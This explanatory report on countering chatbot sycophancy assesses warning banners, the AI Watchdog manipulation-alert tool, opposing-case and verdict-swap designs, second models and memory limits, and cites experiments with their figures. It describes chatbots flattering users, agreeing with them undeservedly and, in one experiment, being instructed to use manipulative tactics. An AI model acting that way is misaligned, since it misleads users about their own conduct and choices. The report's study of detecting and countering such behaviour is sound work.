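Sycophancy warnings can be useful even if they don't change beliefs. In the banner experiment, they slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how likely they said they were to return to it. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about her marriage may want to know that it tends to take the user's side, and she can consider this before any conversation has influenced her.

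Labels are also easier to enforce than a ban on sycophancy. An inspector can see at once whether a label is there, but enforcing a ban requires a test that can tell deserved agreement from undeserved agreement.

Labels on specific false claims do change beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) as evidence that such labels make people less likely to believe or share false posts.

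The main difference between a fact-checker's label and a sycophancy banner is that the label gives readers evidence about a particular post. Suppose fact-checkers label 60% of false posts and 1% of true ones. A reader who thinks a post is 50% likely to be true should lower that to under 2% on seeing the label. A sycophancy banner appears above every reply, so it can't give users evidence about any particular one.

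Someone has also checked the labeled post against outside evidence, while nobody has investigated the weekend trip from which the woman excluded her friend. Ibrahim and colleagues add that users may find sycophancy harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns how they see themselves.

A drawback of selective labels is that they make everything without a label look more reliable. In the example, the reader should become 71% confident in an unlabeled post if fact-checkers catch 60% of false posts, but a reader who thinks they catch nearly all of them will trust unlabeled posts too much. A tool that flags sycophantic replies could likewise make the flattery it misses more convincing.

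### Six designs

The table lists designs that either give the user more specific information than a banner does or change what she does. The last column shows what researchers measured in the closest available studies.

| Design | What the user sees | Problem it addresses | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reply | An alert beside a suspicious reply | A banner doesn't say which reply to doubt | Choices, not beliefs |
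| Opposing case | The best argument for the friend's side | She has no competing account of the quarrel | Beliefs about conspiracy theories, not quarrels |
| Verdict for the other party | What the same chatbot says when the friend's side comes first | She thinks she earned the agreement | Models' verdicts, not users' beliefs |
| Evidence first | Questions about what happened, before any opinion | The chatbot responds to her conclusion | How well people judged arguments |
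| Second model | Another model's answer beside the first | She relies on one agreeable source | Beliefs about conspiracy theories, after a correction |
| Limited memory | A chatbot that starts afresh, or a setting to make it do so | The chatbot adapts to what it knows about her | Models' answers, not users' beliefs |

### Flagging a reply as it appears

AI Watchdog, a tool that Poonsiriwong and colleagues presented in August 2026, monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulative replies. An animated dog beside the chat barks when a separate AI model detects one of five tactics. The alert shows the suspected tactic and a question about the exchange, for example to prompt the user to reconsider a suggestion. The tool doesn't change the chatbot's reply or tell the user what to do.

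In the experiment, which also tested prebunking, each participant had 28 exchanges with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, 15 about a trip to Paris and 13 about a presentation on social media. In ten of these exchanges, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use one of the tactics, and the participant then made a choice. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and gave only one plain sentence to a nearby hotel that was cheaper and had better reviews.

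Five groups had 30 people each. Two groups got alerts during the conversation, and one of those groups had to type a response to each alert before continuing. Two other groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of those also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last group got no help.

| Group | Slanted suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
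| Lesson and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written response | 63.0% |

The dismissible alert's 18-point advantage over no help (95% interval roughly 8 to 28 points) was the only statistically significant one. In the hotel choice, 50% of people without help picked the worse hotel, versus 13% of those who got dismissible alerts.

These results don't show that timing made the difference. The dismissible alert beat the two lessons by only about 6 points and the alert that required a response by 9. With groups this small, either gap could easily be chance.

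If requiring a response did make the alert less effective, one possible reason is that people used their responses to justify the choice they already preferred. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. It would fit the belief perseverance experiments, in which students who wrote explanations held on to unsupported beliefs more strongly.

The alerts changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who got alerts did not report significantly more manipulation afterward than those who got no help. Perhaps an alert only made people hesitate over whatever suggestion they had just read.

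Hesitating over every suggestion would show general suspicion rather than better judgment. To distinguish them, the researchers would need to compare how often people accepted ordinary suggestions, but they do not report those rates. The choices also had no consequences, since nobody had to pay for the worse hotel.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about sycophancy in the sense of an AI agreeing with a user who is wrong. For its sycophantic replies, the chatbot was told to compliment the user's taste or instincts and then make a suggestion. The detector looked for empty flattery such as "You're so insightful!" It might miss a calm reply telling the woman that her decision made sense, the kind of agreement people most easily mistake for an honest opinion.

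### Showing the other side

An interface could put the strongest case for the woman's friend directly below the chatbot's verdict. This would give her a competing account of the quarrel, which the research on retractions suggests she needs. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend that models include several perspectives in their replies, but they did not test this.

The best evidence that this could change beliefs comes from corrective messages about conspiracy theories, which worked much better when they addressed people's own reasons for believing them. But a chatbot arguing for the friend would have to guess at his side, and a persuasive guess could make the woman doubt herself when she had behaved well. If the opposing case appears after every verdict, she also can't infer from its presence whether she was wrong, so she has to judge the arguments themselves.

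The interface could instead show her whether the chatbot would have sided with her friend too. It would rewrite her account from his point of view, submit that version to the same chatbot in a new conversation, and display both verdicts. *ELEPHANT* used a similar method to test models.

A user could use the second verdict to judge how much weight to give the first. Suppose exactly one of the two friends was in the wrong, and the chatbot clears 95% of people who are right and 85% of people who are wrong. The woman starts out 60% sure that she was right. If the chatbot clears both her and her friend, the verdicts cancel out and she should still be 60% sure. If it clears only her, she should be 83% sure.

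At these rates, the chatbot would also clear him about nine times in ten, so she would usually find that its support meant nothing. Unlike a banner, this shows her that the chatbot's agreement was undeserved in her own case, and it does so without implying that she was wrong.

The calculation assumes that the chatbot judges the two accounts independently and that the rewriting is fair. Even a fair rewrite contains only the facts she chose to mention. The friend's real account would be better, but even if he has discussed the quarrel with a chatbot, the company could not show her that conversation without his permission.

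### Asking first and asking elsewhere

A chatbot could ask questions before giving an opinion. It might ask the woman what she had told her friend about the trip, when he found out and what he said. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this interview style as another way to avoid immediate validation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI improved people's judgment of arguments more by asking questions than by explaining what was wrong.

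The choice of question matters. Asking why she left him out invites her to justify herself, which could strengthen her belief before the chatbot answers. Asking what she had promised him might bring up a fact that counts against her. Asking for her verdict first would give the chatbot an opinion to agree with, which is the problem that rewriting statements as questions tries to avoid.

Other designs have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that this has reduced overreliance on AI in single decisions, but three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. These designs seem better suited to tasks with a checkable answer than to quarrels, where people have usually already made up their minds.

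A second model's answer would be most useful when it disagrees. If the first chatbot's agreement has raised the woman's confidence from 60% to 63%, agreement from an equally sycophantic second chatbot should raise it only to 65%, while an objection should lower it to 36%. Both figures assume that the models make errors independently, but models trained in similar ways on similar text probably share many errors, so their agreement would be even weaker evidence.

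When an interface shows answers from two models side by side, users may take a match as strong confirmation. The interface could reduce this risk by giving the second model a different task, such as listing the assumptions in the first model's answer or the questions it left out. The chatbot that corrected AI-created conspiracy beliefs had a similar task.

### Limiting what the chatbot remembers

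Chatbots increasingly store details about their users, which can make the chatbots more agreeable. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in daily life for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then compared how five models responded with and without this history.

The conversation history made four of the five models more agreeable. A condensed profile of the user, which many newer systems keep in memory, had the largest effect. Models also became more likely to mirror users' political views, but only when the conversations revealed those views.

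Some models agreed more even after long stretches of random text from artificial conversations, so a long history may make a model more agreeable whether or not it includes personal details. Deleting a profile would not fix that, but starting a new conversation might.

Personalization can also lead a model to challenge users more when it gives advice. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user descriptions, including age, education and personality. Another model compared their answers with answers written without a description.

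Personalized answers were generally more validating and deferential. But when people asked for personal advice, models given a description of the user were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. On 250 Reddit posts whose writers were at fault, the descriptions did not significantly change how much models accepted the writer's framing or how they assigned responsibility. In debates, personalization made models more open to the user's position. Over ten rounds, one model also abandoned its own position significantly more often when its opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience.

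The two studies are hard to compare because one used real histories and the other used short invented profiles. Both graded models' answers, so neither shows whether a chatbot with less memory would change what users believe. But they suggest that memory can make a chatbot more validating about a quarrel without changing whom it blames.

New York's new law bars chatbots from using personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This would stop a chatbot from building up a flattering picture of a teenager over months, but not from agreeing with her repeatedly in one evening. A memory limit could also remove useful evidence. If the woman had told the chatbot in March that she had invited her friend, it could not remind her in May without that memory.

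Adults could instead have a switch that stops the AI from using stored information to answer a single question. The MIT and Penn State researchers recommend giving people control over personalization in long conversations. A user who likes being agreed with may never use the switch, so the default matters more than whether the switch exists.

### Interruptions and false alarms

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people stop responding to repeated warnings, although varying a warning's appearance slows this down. People also tend to ignore warnings that interrupt a task, but do so much less when the same warning appears at a quieter moment. For the woman, that moment might be when she closes the chat or starts writing to her friend. Participants in the AI Watchdog experiment used it for only one session of 30 to 40 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how they would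 respond to the dog after a month.

The detector also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible alerts, it produced about 13 alerts in 28 exchanges, about four of them when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate anyone. It missed about one of the ten planned manipulations.

If manipulation were rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of alerts would be false. With the same error rates and manipulation in one reply out of 20, about five of every six alerts would be false, and users would soon learn to dismiss the alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study in which mistaken monitors led people away from accurate information.

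A very sycophantic chatbot creates the opposite problem. Konigsberg describes an analysis of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, which found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. A perfect detector would have interrupted most replies, and its alerts would have given those users little more information than a permanent banner. In such conversations, an alert would work better if it appeared once and offered something new, such as the verdict for the other party.

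A monitor also has to read everything the user writes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They therefore want the monitor to run on the user's own device, but their prototype ran on a server.

### A false sense of protection

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer a "false sense of protection." A company could point to its banner as proof that it had dealt with sycophancy, and a regulator could accept this because the banner is easy to check. Users might also rely on a monitor to catch flattery and become less careful themselves. No experiment described here tested either possibility, but a company can guard against mistaking a banner for proof by measuring users' beliefs with and without its safeguard.

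Konigsberg argues that protecting individual users isn't enough, because they talk to other people afterward. He extended the simulation by Chandra and colleagues so that each user talked to the chatbot and then discussed the question with a friend who trusted her. Users who knew about sycophancy almost never became falsely certain themselves. Yet they affected their friends' beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did.

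This result is probably less bad than it sounds. Konigsberg measured how far the friend's belief differed from what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, which would have taught the user something true to pass on. A user who rightly ignores a sycophantic chatbot learns little and has little to tell her friend, and this measure of harm includes that missing knowledge as well as any false belief. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the effect on friends by about 85%, perhaps because users then had more accurate information to share. Warnings and alerts can't supply that information if the chatbot leaves it out.
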